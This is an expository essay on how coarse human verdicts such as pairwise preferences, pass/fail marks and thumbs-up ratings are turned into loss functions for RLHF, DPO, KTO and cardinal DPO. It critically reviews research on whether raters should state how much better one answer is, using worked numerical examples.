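# What is lost when coarse human judgments become graded training targets

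## How a yes-or-no verdict becomes a number to train on

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, first learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text. This makes it fluent but not yet helpful. Asked a question, it may ramble on with whatever tends to follow such questions on web pages. Developers therefore train it further on judgments of its answers, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF relies on people finding it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one themselves, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts among the field's core intuitions.

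A person gives a coarse judgment by picking one of two answers or marking an answer wrong. Training needs a finer measure because it adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, in whatever direction lowers a loss, which measures how far the model's output is from a target. Somebody therefore has to choose a formula that turns the judgment into a loss. Any such formula assumes something about how strong the judgment was, how certain it was and what it was about, none of which the person stated.

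### Four kinds of verdict

A verdict here means a coarse judgment, and the most studied kind is a preference between two answers. For example, someone asks a chatbot for a wedding toast, gets two drafts side by side, and picks the second. The choice may be close to random. Lambert illustrates how noisy such data can be with a screenshot in which ChatGPT offered two replies with nearly the same content.

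A pass/fail mark applies to one answer at a time. A sum either matches the answer key or doesn't, and a piece of code either passes its tests or fails. Often a program does the marking, and the human judgment came earlier, when somebody wrote the key or the tests.

A thumbs-up also applies to a single answer, but there is no answer key. A reader who asks how to stop a tap dripping, and finds that the advice works, might give the reply a thumbs-up because it was correct, but might equally do so because it was friendly or short.

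Annotators can highlight words to show why they chose a label. For example, a forum moderator marks the comment "You are a complete idiot and a liar" as abusive and highlights "idiot" and "liar". The software stores the highlighting as a rationale mask, a row with one entry per word: 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1.

### Cross-entropy, and what a probability claims

The pass/fail mark has the shortest route into training. Let the model output a probability p that an answer is correct, and let t be the mark, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The usual loss is cross-entropy:

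loss = −[t log p + (1 − t) log(1 − p)]

Only one of the two terms in the loss is nonzero for any given mark. If the model puts the chance of a pass, p, at 0.8, the loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22, if the answer passes and −log 0.2, or 1.61, if it fails (using natural logarithms). The loss for a passing answer reaches zero only at p = 1, so the target is complete certainty even if the grader was guessing.

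Lambert describes outcome reward models, which are networks trained in this way to predict whether an answer is right. In the standard version, every token (a word or a piece of one) gets the same label as the whole answer. A sound line of working in a failed solution therefore gets the target 0, although nobody judged that line.

Cross-entropy can also be used to train on the highlighted words. Models of this type have attention weights, which are numbers adding up to one that set how much each word contributes at a given point in the computation. Dividing the moderator's mask by its sum gives 0, 0, 0, 0, ½, 0, 0, ½, which also adds up to one. Training can then push the attention weights towards these values with the loss −½ log a₅ − ½ log a₈, where a₅ and a₈ are the weights on "idiot" and "liar". Even attention over all eight words gives a loss of log 8, or 2.08. The lowest possible loss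 is 0.69, which requires exactly half the attention on each highlighted word and none on "complete". The moderator highlighted the two words but did not specify how attention should be divided between them.

Since p is a probability, one can check it against outcomes. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise at every other level of confidence. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) explains expected calibration error, the most common measure of miscalibration. To compute it, one sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

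For example, a model might give five answers, with confidences of 55%, 65%, 85%, 90% and 95%, and get the second and fourth wrong. Splitting the answers at 80% confidence gives two bins. The lower bin has an average confidence of 60% and one right answer out of two, a gap of 0.10. The upper bin has an average confidence of 90% and two right answers out of three, a gap of 0.233. The expected calibration error is (2/5 × 0.10) + (3/5 × 0.233) = 0.18, and the model is overconfident in both bins.

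That figure is doubtful because it depends on how the answers are binned. Giving each of the five answers its own bin raises the error to 0.44, even though the model hasn't changed. *V-ECE* (2026) notes that the binned estimate is biased and tends to be too high. Five answers are also far too few for a reliable estimate. A low error also doesn't make a model useful. Pavlovic gives the example of a classifier that answers "cat" to every picture with 70% confidence. If seven of ten pictures show cats, its calibration error is zero.

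### From a preference to a score

A preference has no obvious p. The standard way to get one is to suppose that each answer has a hidden score, r, and that the chance of choosing A over B depends on the gap between the two scores. The logistic function turns the gap into a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

It equals 0.5 at zero, climbs towards 1 for large positive z and sinks towards 0 for large negative z. Putting the score gap into it gives the Bradley-Terry model, after the two statisticians who published it in 1952:

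P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

The gap r(A) − r(B) is the margin. A margin of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a person picks A, and a margin of 3 to a 95% chance. Now apply cross-entropy with t = 1, because the person did pick A, and the Bradley-Terry loss drops out:

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

A reward model is a network fitted with this loss. Developers usually start from a language model and attach a small layer that converts its final internal state into a single number, the score. They run both answers through the network, compute the loss from the two scores, and adjust the parameters so that the chosen answer scores higher next time. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes the procedure as logistic regression on score differences and points out that adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. Unlike a school grade, the score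 therefore has an arbitrary zero point, which can differ from prompt to prompt.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the formula: that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C; that one number per answer captures everything relevant; that only the difference between the numbers matters; and that comparisons are independent of one another and unaffected by who is judging. It adds that real data often violate these assumptions. Most practitioners know this but use the formula anyway because it gives a simple loss that works tolerably well.

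### From a score to a changed model

The reward model only grades. To change the language model itself, developers use reinforcement learning: the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of answers that scored well. Left alone, this process tends to find odd answers that the reward model overrates, since the reward model learned from a limited set of comparisons and has to guess elsewhere. So developers add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The quantity they maximise is

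average reward − β × drift

where drift is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average, over the model's own answers, of log(π/π₀). Here π is the probability the model now gives an answer and π₀ the probability the starting model gave it. The setting β (beta) fixes the price of drift, and a large β keeps the model close to where it began.

This problem has an exact solution in theory. Zhao proves that the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ × e^(r/β). Developers can use pass/fail marks directly as rewards, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, without a reward model. If the starting model solves a problem half the time, the best model solves it 73% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.5, and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1. The marks are the same in all three cases, but the developers' choice of β determines how much a pass changes the model.

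Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that one can run the solution backwards. If the best model follows from the rewards, then the rewards follow from the best model:

r = β log(π/π₀) + a term that depends only on the prompt

In a comparison between two answers to the same prompt, the extra term cancels. What remains goes straight into the Bradley-Terry loss:

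loss = −log σ(β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)])

This is direct preference optimization, or DPO. It needs only the preference pairs and a frozen copy of the starting model, with no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The margin is now β times the change in the log-odds of A over B since training began, so every pair starts at a margin of zero. With β = 0.1, reaching a margin of 1 means multiplying the odds of A over B by e^10, or roughly 22,000. Such a large change is possible because the probability of a whole answer is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, so small shifts in each compound.

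The thumbs-up is the awkward case, because there is no B. Kahneman-Tversky optimization, or KTO, gets round this by comparing the answer with a baseline instead. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) writes the loss out. Let s be log(π/π₀) for the answer and z₀ the baseline. Then

loss for a thumbs-up = λ₊ × [1 − σ(β(s − z₀))]

loss for a thumbs-down = λ₋ × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − s))]

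A thumbs-up pushes the answer's probability above the baseline and a thumbs-down pushes it below. The weights λ₊ and λ₋ let developers count dislikes more heavily than likes, or the reverse, an idea from the psychology of gains and losses. *KTO* (2024), which introduced this way of training on unpaired marks, found that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model still beat its DPO counterpart after the experimenters discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples. However, those marks came from splitting up preference pairs, so the result is stronger evidence about the arithmetic than about what users mean by a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

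### A typo and a piece of medical advice

In one of two preference pairs adapted from *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025), answer B contains an obvious spelling error and answer A is the same text with the error corrected. In the other, B gives dangerously wrong medical advice and A gives accurate advice. Nearly everybody would choose A both times, and the dataset records both choices the same way, as "A is better."

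The table shows the loss for each pair at three margins and its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the margin grows. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss is −(1 − σ(margin)), which is negative, so widening the margin lowers the loss.

| Margin | Probability of choosing A | Loss, typo pair | Loss, medical pair | Gradient, typo pair | Gradient, medical pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
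| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 | −0.500 | −0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.313 | −0.269 | −0.269 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.049 | −0.047 | −0.047 |

The columns match because the formula's only input is the margin, so the loss doesn't reflect how much is at stake in each pair. If a training step raises the typo pair's margin from 0 to 1 and lowers the medical pair's from 1 to 0, the typo pair's loss falls from 0.693 to 0.313 and the medical pair's rises from 0.313 to 0.693. The total loss stays at 1.006, even though the model now rates dangerous advice as highly as sound advice.

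The weight DPO's gradient gives each pair depends only on how well the model already ranks that pair, not on whether a patient's health is at stake. Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO to give more weight to pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. If the medical pair has reached a margin of 3 while the typo pair is still at 0, the typo pair gets about ten times the weight.

The two pairs change the network differently, because the gradient passes back through different texts and moves different parameters. Other comparisons in the dataset also affect the final scores, and only experiments can show whether trained scores track strength of preference. But the label itself doesn't record that strength. Asking a hundred people about each pair would barely help, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, because a trivial improvement that everyone notices and a vital one both produce choice rates near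 100%. They add that most real datasets have only one comparison per pair anyway.

### Never collected, discarded, invented

For the medical pair, the interface offered only two buttons, so raters could not record the difference between a nuisance and a danger. Changing the loss function later cannot recover that difference from their verdicts alone, though other data might.

In other cases people do supply the information, but the training pipeline discards it. Anthropic's early work on chat assistants used an eight-point scale, from "A much better" to "B much better". According to Lambert, the developers reduced these ratings to a binary choice before fitting the reward model, which is still the most common practice. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same complaint about graded scales in general, that annotators state how much better an answer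 is and methods built for binary choices largely ignore it. Disagreement among annotators is lost in a similar way. If seven of ten annotators see a cat in a blurry picture and the dataset records only the majority vote, the target becomes 1, whereas a soft label would have kept the 0.7. This kind of loss is easier to repair, provided someone kept the original ratings.

The loss function also adds information that the annotators never gave, such as the half-and-half attention on "idiot" and "liar" or the target of 1 for an annotator who was hesitating. Attempts to restore the strength of judgments can do the same. Afsharrad and colleagues describe how the team behind Meta's Llama 2 model tried required margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades from "significantly better" to "negligibly better". The engineers added the equal spacing to grades that the annotators had only put in order.

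Researchers disagree about which of these does the most harm. Some, including Whitfill and Slocum, blame the label, because if people never say how much better an answer is, training has to make trade-offs without that information. Others think binary verdicts are enough, because verdicts from many people on many pairs average out into something usable. Others blame the loss function, which treats a bare "A is better" as certain and so keeps widening the margin without limit. Some also doubt that the verdict was about quality in the first place, in which case a finer scale or a better loss would only reproduce the wrong thing more precisely.

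## The case that people must be asked how much better, not only which is better

Whitfill and Slocum present the strongest version of the view that the problem starts with the labels, before any loss function is applied. They prove that no training method can reliably find the best model from records of the form "A is better than B", and they propose asking people how much better A is.

### Two customers with the same data

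Suppose a developer can build one of two models that differ on only two prompts. Model 1 gives accurate medical advice but leaves a spelling error in a greeting-card verse. Model 2 spells the verse correctly but gives dangerous medical advice. A clinic would want Model 1. A card publisher would want Model 2, because its staff never ask the model about medicine and it would print the error on 50,000 cards.

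If the clinic and the publisher label the same pairs of answers, both will prefer accurate advice to dangerous advice, and both will prefer the verse without the error. Their datasets will be identical, so training on either one produces the same model, which is wrong for one of the two customers. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because they would agree on those too.

That is essentially the proof. The formal theorem is that no algorithm can take a dataset of ordinal comparisons, however large, and output the most preferred model for every possible preference and every feasible set of models. It applies to RLHF, DPO and any other method that learns from comparisons alone.

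A model is "feasible" if training can reach it, which means it must be close enough to the starting model and within what the network can represent. This limit matters because if training could improve every answer independently, the developer would deliver both good advice and good spelling, and knowing the order of the answers would be enough. The strength of a preference matters only when improving the answer to one prompt makes another worse. To show that such trade-offs occur, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Since these were validation examples, some of the increases may reflect imperfect generalisation rather than a forced trade-off.

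The theorem isn't about conflict between users. Whitfill and Slocum assume a single preference, which they take to be the developer's, and they borrow four axioms for it from decision theory: it is complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Given these, the value of a model is a sum over prompts of the average score r of its answers. Two sets of scores, r and r′, express the same preference exactly when

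r′(x, y) = a × r(x, y) + b(x)

where x is the prompt, y the answer and a a positive number. The constant b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, so the arbitrary zero point of a Bradley-Terry score does no harm. The multiplier a, however, must be the same for all prompts. Scores need a common unit, and a comparison between two answers to one prompt doesn't supply it.

Strength of preference can matter within a single prompt too. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes a system choosing between a risky action, usually good but occasionally catastrophic, and a safe one that is always mediocre. The right choice depends on how much worse the catastrophe is, not only on knowing that good beats mediocre and mediocre beats catastrophic.

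The theorem treats each verdict as fixed, but real people waver, and they may waver more when two answers are close. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) points out that many repeated Bradley-Terry choices by one person would recover that person's scores, up to a constant. Repetition would help little with the typo and medical pairs, though, because choices there hardly vary. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that no method always succeeds, but not how often comparisons mislead training.

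### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum use money as a common unit. Economists have long measured how much people value something by their willingness to pay, the most they would give up to have it. Here, a labeller ranks two answers and then states the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one.

Training then fits the difference in scores to the stated amount, w. The squared error replaces the Bradley-Terry loss:

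loss = (r(A) − r(B) − w)²

Suppose a labeller would pay $0.20 to have the typo fixed and $5 to have the medical advice corrected. If w is that amount and both margins are zero, the squared-error losses are 0.04 and 25. The gradient, 2 × (margin − w), is −0.4 for the typo pair and −10 for the medical pair, which is 25 times as large. The Bradley-Terry loss gave both pairs a gradient of −0.5. Squared error also stops raising the margin once it reaches w, because the loss is then zero.

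The same replacement works in DPO. Whitfill and Slocum call the result cardinal direct preference optimization, or cardinal DPO:

loss = (β log[π(A)/π₀(A)] − β log[π(B)/π₀(B)] − w)²

Cardinal DPO uses the same regression as an earlier method called REBEL, but people judge how much better one response is than another. REBEL took those amounts from a reward model trained on ordinary comparisons.

A companion theorem gives a guarantee that comparisons lack. With enough data to cover every prompt and every pair of answers, reinforcement learning on scores fitted to willingness to pay always selects the most preferred feasible model. The guarantee holds only in that limit, and only if the stated amounts are right and value is linear in money, so that one $5 improvement is worth exactly five $1 improvements. Linearity seems reasonable for small sums.

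### Do people mean the prices they state?

Nobody in the study actually paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum justify this by citing a review of experiments comparing hypothetical and real payments, which found that the two usually don't differ greatly. That review, *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, covers 83 observations from 28 studies. It reports a median ratio of stated to actual payment of 1.35, though a few extreme cases pulled the mean up to 2.60. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) puts the average overstatement at 21% across 77 studies.

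Both reviews found that the overstatement is larger for more valuable goods, which distorts trade-offs. A uniform overstatement, such as everyone doubling every price, would be harmless because the multiplier a would absorb it. Murphy and colleagues estimate that a stated $10 corresponds to roughly $10 in real payment, while a stated $32.50 corresponds to only about $16.25. An improvement priced at 3.25 times another would then be worth only about 1.6 times as much. These figures come from comparing different studies and goods, so they may not carry over to one labeller pricing chatbot answers, and the bias seems to be minor for small amounts. Still, the errors would fall on the high-stakes pairs, which are the reason for asking about price.

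Money may not be the best unit even when the payments are real. *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice* (Hascher, Desai and Krajbich, 2021) reports two experiments in which ratings on an arbitrary scale predicted people's choices better than incentivised prices did. Predicting which item someone picks is a different task from measuring how much they value it, so this doesn't refute the proposal, but it does weaken the assumption that dollars are automatically more meaningful than points.

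People also use different scales, so one labeller's $5 may be another's $50. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, and argue that this does no harm because scores can be multiplied by any constant. That is true only if the same constant is applied to everything. Using a different constant for each labeller changes the trade-offs between items that different people priced, and is safe only if the labellers differ in their units and not in how much was at stake in the items they happened to get. Kaufmann and colleagues are more cautious. They infer strength of preference from signals such as response time, and use only the order of those signals within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. In simulations, their method matched a Bradley-Terry model's performance with 61 to 83% of the data.

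### 25,000 priced comparisons

Five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, judged how much better one chatbot answer was than the other in more than 25,000 pairs. The pairs came from Anthropic's published preference data and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models. Some labels put a price on the improvement, and others give its value relative to a reference improvement set to 1. Whitfill and Slocum included both kinds in the dataset, which they named CardinalPrefs.

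The labellers reported that giving an amount took 6 to 10% longer than choosing alone. This figure is anecdotal and surprisingly low compared with earlier evidence. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site did seven tasks, with 100 people on each, some giving numbers and others comparing pairs. Scoring took longer in all seven tasks, from 36% longer for rating advertising taglines to more than three and a half times as long for counting spelling mistakes. Scoring was also less accurate. When the experimenters turned the numbers into rankings, people estimating distances between cities got the order wrong 46% of the time, against 17% for people who compared the distances directly.

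The two studies collected different kinds of judgment, though. The workers on Amazon's site scored each item on its own, whereas the CardinalPrefs labellers saw both answers, chose one, and then put a price on the difference. Their choice is therefore still usable even if the price is inaccurate. Shah and colleagues also measured only how well numbers reproduce an order, which is little evidence of whether they capture strength of preference.

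It is hard to tell how noisy the prices are, because each training item has only one person's label. Labellers agreed about 67% of the time on a small separate set, but Whitfill and Slocum don't specify whether they agreed on the better answer or on the amount. As a check that the amounts make sense, they also print one low-priced and one high-priced example, each picked at random from its group. The low-priced pair, at 0.13, has two accurate explanations of "nuclear family". In the high-priced pair, at 6.34, the rejected answer to a question about data structures is just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, so the labeller was right to price the difference highly, but the case was easy to judge.

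### Checking Bradley-Terry against the prices

Whitfill and Slocum use the dataset to argue that Bradley-Terry scores don't already contain the missing strengths. As one piece of evidence, they reason that under Bradley-Terry the amounts should follow a logistic distribution, but the real ones are more sharply peaked, with thinner tails. This is weak evidence, because the Bradley-Terry formula describes how repeated choices on one pair vary and doesn't restrict how strengths are spread over 25,000 different pairs, some trivial and some important.

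The other piece of evidence looks stronger. They trained one model with DPO and one with cardinal DPO, computed the margin each gave to held-out pairs, and compared these margins with the stated amounts. Cardinal DPO's mean squared error was 55.92% lower. They argue that the two errors should have been similar if the stated amounts were pure noise or if DPO had already captured the strengths of preference.

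That inference holds only if both sets of margins are in the same units. Suppose the labellers state amounts of 1, 2 and 3 for three pairs, and DPO gives margins of 3, 6 and 9. DPO has recovered the relative strengths perfectly, yet its mean squared error is 18.7. A useless model that gives every pair a margin of zero has an error of 4.7, which is 75% lower. For training, Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the amounts to match the standard deviation of Bradley-Terry scores, which would help if they also used the rescaled amounts in the check. They don't describe rescaling DPO's margins for the comparison. Cardinal DPO also had an advantage because it was trained to minimise the same error that the check measured.

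The Pearson distance correlation, which Kaufmann and colleagues propose for this purpose, would avoid the problem. It compares the sizes of true and predicted differences, and multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change it. Without a measure like this, we can't tell from the 55.92% whether the model lacks information about strength or expresses it in different units.

### Does training on prices produce better models?

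The cleanest of Whitfill and Slocum's three experiments tests the theorem almost directly. They took pairs of models that differed on three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which model was better overall. Labellers also chose and priced the better answer on each prompt. DPO and cardinal DPO then each adjusted only the two models' shares in a mixture that began at half and half. A method was right if it gave more weight to a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the other.

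The setting is small enough to work out which model each method favours. If each model gives one fixed answer per prompt, DPO favours the model that wins on more prompts, and cardinal DPO favours the one with the larger total of stated amounts. The experiment therefore tests whether people's overall choices follow the number of wins or the total amount.

They mostly follow the sum. Over 401 cases, cardinal DPO was right 90.27% of the time and DPO 83.29%. The methods disagreed in only 48 cases, and in those cardinal DPO was right 91.67% of the time and DPO 33.33%. These two figures add up to more than 100% because both methods count as right when the labeller is indifferent. They imply 12 such ties and 36 cases with a clear preference, of which cardinal DPO got 32 right and DPO 4.

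So amounts carry information about what people want overall, and when they conflict with a count of wins, they are usually the better guide. But they conflicted in only 12% of cases, and the result may also be somewhat overstated. A labeller who has just priced three differences may simply add them up when asked for an overall verdict. Whitfill and Slocum also report that they piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which tends to inflate an effect.

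The next experiment used ordinary training but artificial preferences. An existing reward model, in place of a human, scored pairs of answers from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. Cardinal DPO received the exact difference between the two scores, while DPO received only its sign. The experimenters then trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with each method and scored its new answers. Cardinal DPO's gain over the starting model was about 50% larger than DPO's. It did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000, and its advantage was concentrated in pairs with large score differences. This shows the benefit of knowing preference strength when the amounts are exact and come from one consistent judge. Prices typed in by five people are neither exact nor consistent, so the 50% figure is best read as an upper estimate.

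The last experiment repeated the training with the human prices from CardinalPrefs. The table gives the share of held-out pairs on which each trained model favoured the preferred response, followed by its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares models' answers to difficult prompts with GPT-4's. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another language model, judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

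| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance, as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Substantive differences only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Style differences only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory. Prices didn't help the model get more pairs right, but they shifted its successes towards the pairs that mattered more and made its results on style worse, which is the trade the clinic would want. The sizes of the effects are less convincing. Both models are close to chance on the full set, and both lose to GPT-4 at least 94% of the time, so a win rate more than 50% higher amounts to only about two extra wins in a hundred. Whitfill and Slocum give standard errors only for the three-prompt experiment and don't report the number of style pairs, though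 66.7% and 55.6% are what six and five out of nine would give.

The results also depend heavily on β, which sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The table uses β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, cardinal DPO's lead on the measure weighted by stated amount grew from 4 points to 28 (75.6% against 47.2%). At β = 0.25 the lead was 5 points, but both models favoured the preferred response on only 34% of all pairs, well below chance. Cardinal DPO led on the weighted measures at every setting, so the direction of the effect looks more reliable than any estimate of its size.

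## The case that binary verdicts are enough

Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem leaves out the variation in real judges' choices, which may already contain the information that the prices were supposed to add. If 95% of people choose A over B but only 55% choose C over D, then A probably beats B by more than C beats D, even though nobody was asked to name an amount.

### Reading strength from disagreement

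This argument needs a model of how people choose. Suppose each answer has a fixed value, r, but a judge perceives it with a random error, e, which differs from answer to answer and from judge to judge. The judge picks A over B whenever

r(A) + e(A) > r(B) + e(B)

or, rearranged, whenever

e(B) − e(A) < r(A) − r(B)

The chance of picking A is therefore the chance that the difference between the two errors is smaller than the gap in value. To calculate it, one needs to know the shape of the errors. If they are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, their difference follows the logistic distribution. The chance that a logistic quantity falls below z is exactly σ(z), so

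P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Errors that follow the normal bell curve lead to a close relative, the Thurstone model.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain that when the options are chatbot answers, the derivation assumes that each answer has one true value, that people's judgments differ from it only by random error, and that the errors have the same shape and spread for every prompt.

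Running the formula backwards recovers the gap from p, the share of people who chose A:

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

The table also gives the gaps that the same shares imply if the errors are normal and their difference has a standard deviation of 1.

| Share choosing A | Gap, Gumbel errors | Gap, normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.64 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 3.09 |

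The two columns use different units, so only the ratios within each column can be compared. The gap at 95% is 2.7 times the gap at 75% with Gumbel errors and 2.4 times with normal errors, a small difference. At 99.9%, the ratios are 6.3 and 4.6. The shape of the errors matters most when people are nearly unanimous, where the data also provide the least evidence about that shape.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. Error-free choices reveal only the order of the options, while choices with logistic noise also reveal the sizes of the gaps between them. According to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), these noisy choices completely determine the best way for the trained system to behave, as long as the judge can see everything relevant.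 *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that error-free choices can fail to do so when actions have uncertain outcomes.

The noise acts as the common unit that Whitfill and Slocum found missing, because a gap of 1 means the same amount of disagreement on every prompt. It means the same difference in value only if judges are equally error-prone on every prompt. If 99% of readers spot the spelling error in the greeting-card verse, but only 60% can tell the accurate medical advice from the dangerous advice, the recovered gaps are 4.6 for the typo and 0.41 for the medicine. The typo then appears to matter eleven times as much because it is easier to see. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result relies very heavily on the precise structure of the noise, and on unlimited repeated comparisons of each pair.

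### One comparison per pair

Real datasets fall far short of unlimited repetition. With a hundred judges and a true share of 75%, the recovered gap of 1.10 has a standard error of 0.23, which is good enough for many purposes. At 95%, the standard error doubles to 0.46. At 99.9%, all hundred judges agree about nine times out of ten, and when they do, the formula gives an infinite gap.

Overlapping comparisons can partly replace repeated ones. If 75% choose A over B and 75% choose B over C, the two log-odds gaps add up to 2.2, which implies that 90% would choose A over C even if nobody compared them. Chatbot Arena has a lot of overlap. Sun and colleagues cite 130 models and 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in more than 26,000 on average. In the data for a reward model, by contrast, an answer typically appears in only one comparison. N answers then get N/2 comparisons, but estimating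 N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N.

Reward models can still work because the network computes each score from the text rather than estimating it separately. A thousand single comparisons between similar answers can therefore provide much the same information as a thousand repetitions of one comparison. Sun and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the gaps between the network's scores converge to the true gaps as the amount of data grows.

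However, their error bound has p(1 − p) in the denominator, where p is close to the true choice probability. If the network's probability is off by 0.0005, the recovered gap is off by 0.002 when p is 0.55 but by roughly 0.5 when p is 0.999. They conclude that annotators should compare answers of fairly similar quality. The answers in the typo and medical pairs, on which nearly everyone agrees, differ more in quality than that.

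### When the order is enough

Sun and colleagues also argue that developers don't need the gaps in the first place. They ask only for order consistency, which means that for any two answers the learned scores, r̂, and the true values, r, differ in the same direction:

[r̂(1) − r̂(2)] × [r(1) − r(2)] > 0

A score with this property can stretch or shrink the gaps between the true values by any amount, provided it never reverses the order of two answers. That is enough for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The same answer wins whether the top three scores are 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 300.

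Sun and colleagues propose a simpler way to learn an order than Bradley-Terry training. They split each comparison into two examples, label the chosen answer 1 and the rejected answer 0, and train an ordinary classifier to predict the label from one answer at a time. The classifier's log-odds serve as the score. The classifier learns an answer's overall chance of winning a comparison, rather than its chance of beating a particular rival. Because it doesn't have to process answers in pairs, developers can use any off-the-shelf classifier, including ones built from decision trees.

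To compare the methods, Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experimental setups. They combined six language models, Anthropic's "helpful" and "harmless" datasets, three ways of sampling answers, six levels of label noise, four dataset sizes, three kinds of reward model and five random seeds. An existing reward model stood in for the human annotators. Its verdicts were more likely to be wrong when two answers had similar scores, and the overall error rate ranged from 5% to 38%. Each newly trained reward model then picked the best of 500 answers to each test prompt, and the existing reward model scored the picks.

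The classifiers generally picked better answers than the Bradley-Terry models, and at one fixed noise level they did so at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. Their performance also fell less as the labels got noisier, though the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The classifiers' general advantage is surprising because they ignored which answers had been compared with each other, and the artificial errors followed the logistic curve that Bradley-Terry assumes.

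The experiments couldn't have shown a need for more than the order of the responses, though, because best-of-500 selection uses only that order. Sun and colleagues chose this method partly because reinforcement learning would have required retraining a language model for every setup, which wasn't feasible for them.

They also found that comparing answers to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing answers to the same prompt, especially when the same-prompt answers were very similar. But the simulated annotator already had a score for every answer on a single scale, so this result doesn't establish that human comparisons could link prompts without asking for prices. It isn't clear how a person should answer when asked whether a wedding toast is better than a tip for fixing a tap. In Whitfill and Slocum's framework, the question has no answer because each prompt has its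 own arbitrary zero.

### When a developer has to trade one prompt against another

The clinic needs more than the order of the answers because it has to choose between Model 1, which gives accurate medical advice and a misspelt verse, and Model 2, which gives dangerous advice and a correct verse. Suppose the scores are −10 for the dangerous advice, 0 for the misspelt verse, 1 for the accurate advice and 3 for the correct verse. Model 1 totals 1 and Model 2 totals −7. If the score for the dangerous advice rises from −10 to −1, the order of the four answers stays the same, but Model 2 now totals 2 and wins. The change wouldn't affect a developer using best-of-N sampling, because the accurate advice and the correct verse still have the top scores for their prompts.

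Reinforcement learning is sensitive to the sizes of the scores even within one prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, consider two answers that people prefer to a decent reference answer 99% and 99.9% of the time. With the price of drift set to 1, training on raw Bradley-Terry scores multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by about 10, although a reader would hardly care which one they got. Wang and colleagues propose replacing the score with

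log σ(r − r of the reference answer)

which leaves the order of the answers to any prompt unchanged and multiplies the odds by only 1.01. The new score flattens out once an answer is good, so training concentrates on prompts where the model still does badly. In their experiments, models trained this way improved more for the same amount of drift. Two reward models that rank the answers to every prompt identically can therefore produce quite different language models.

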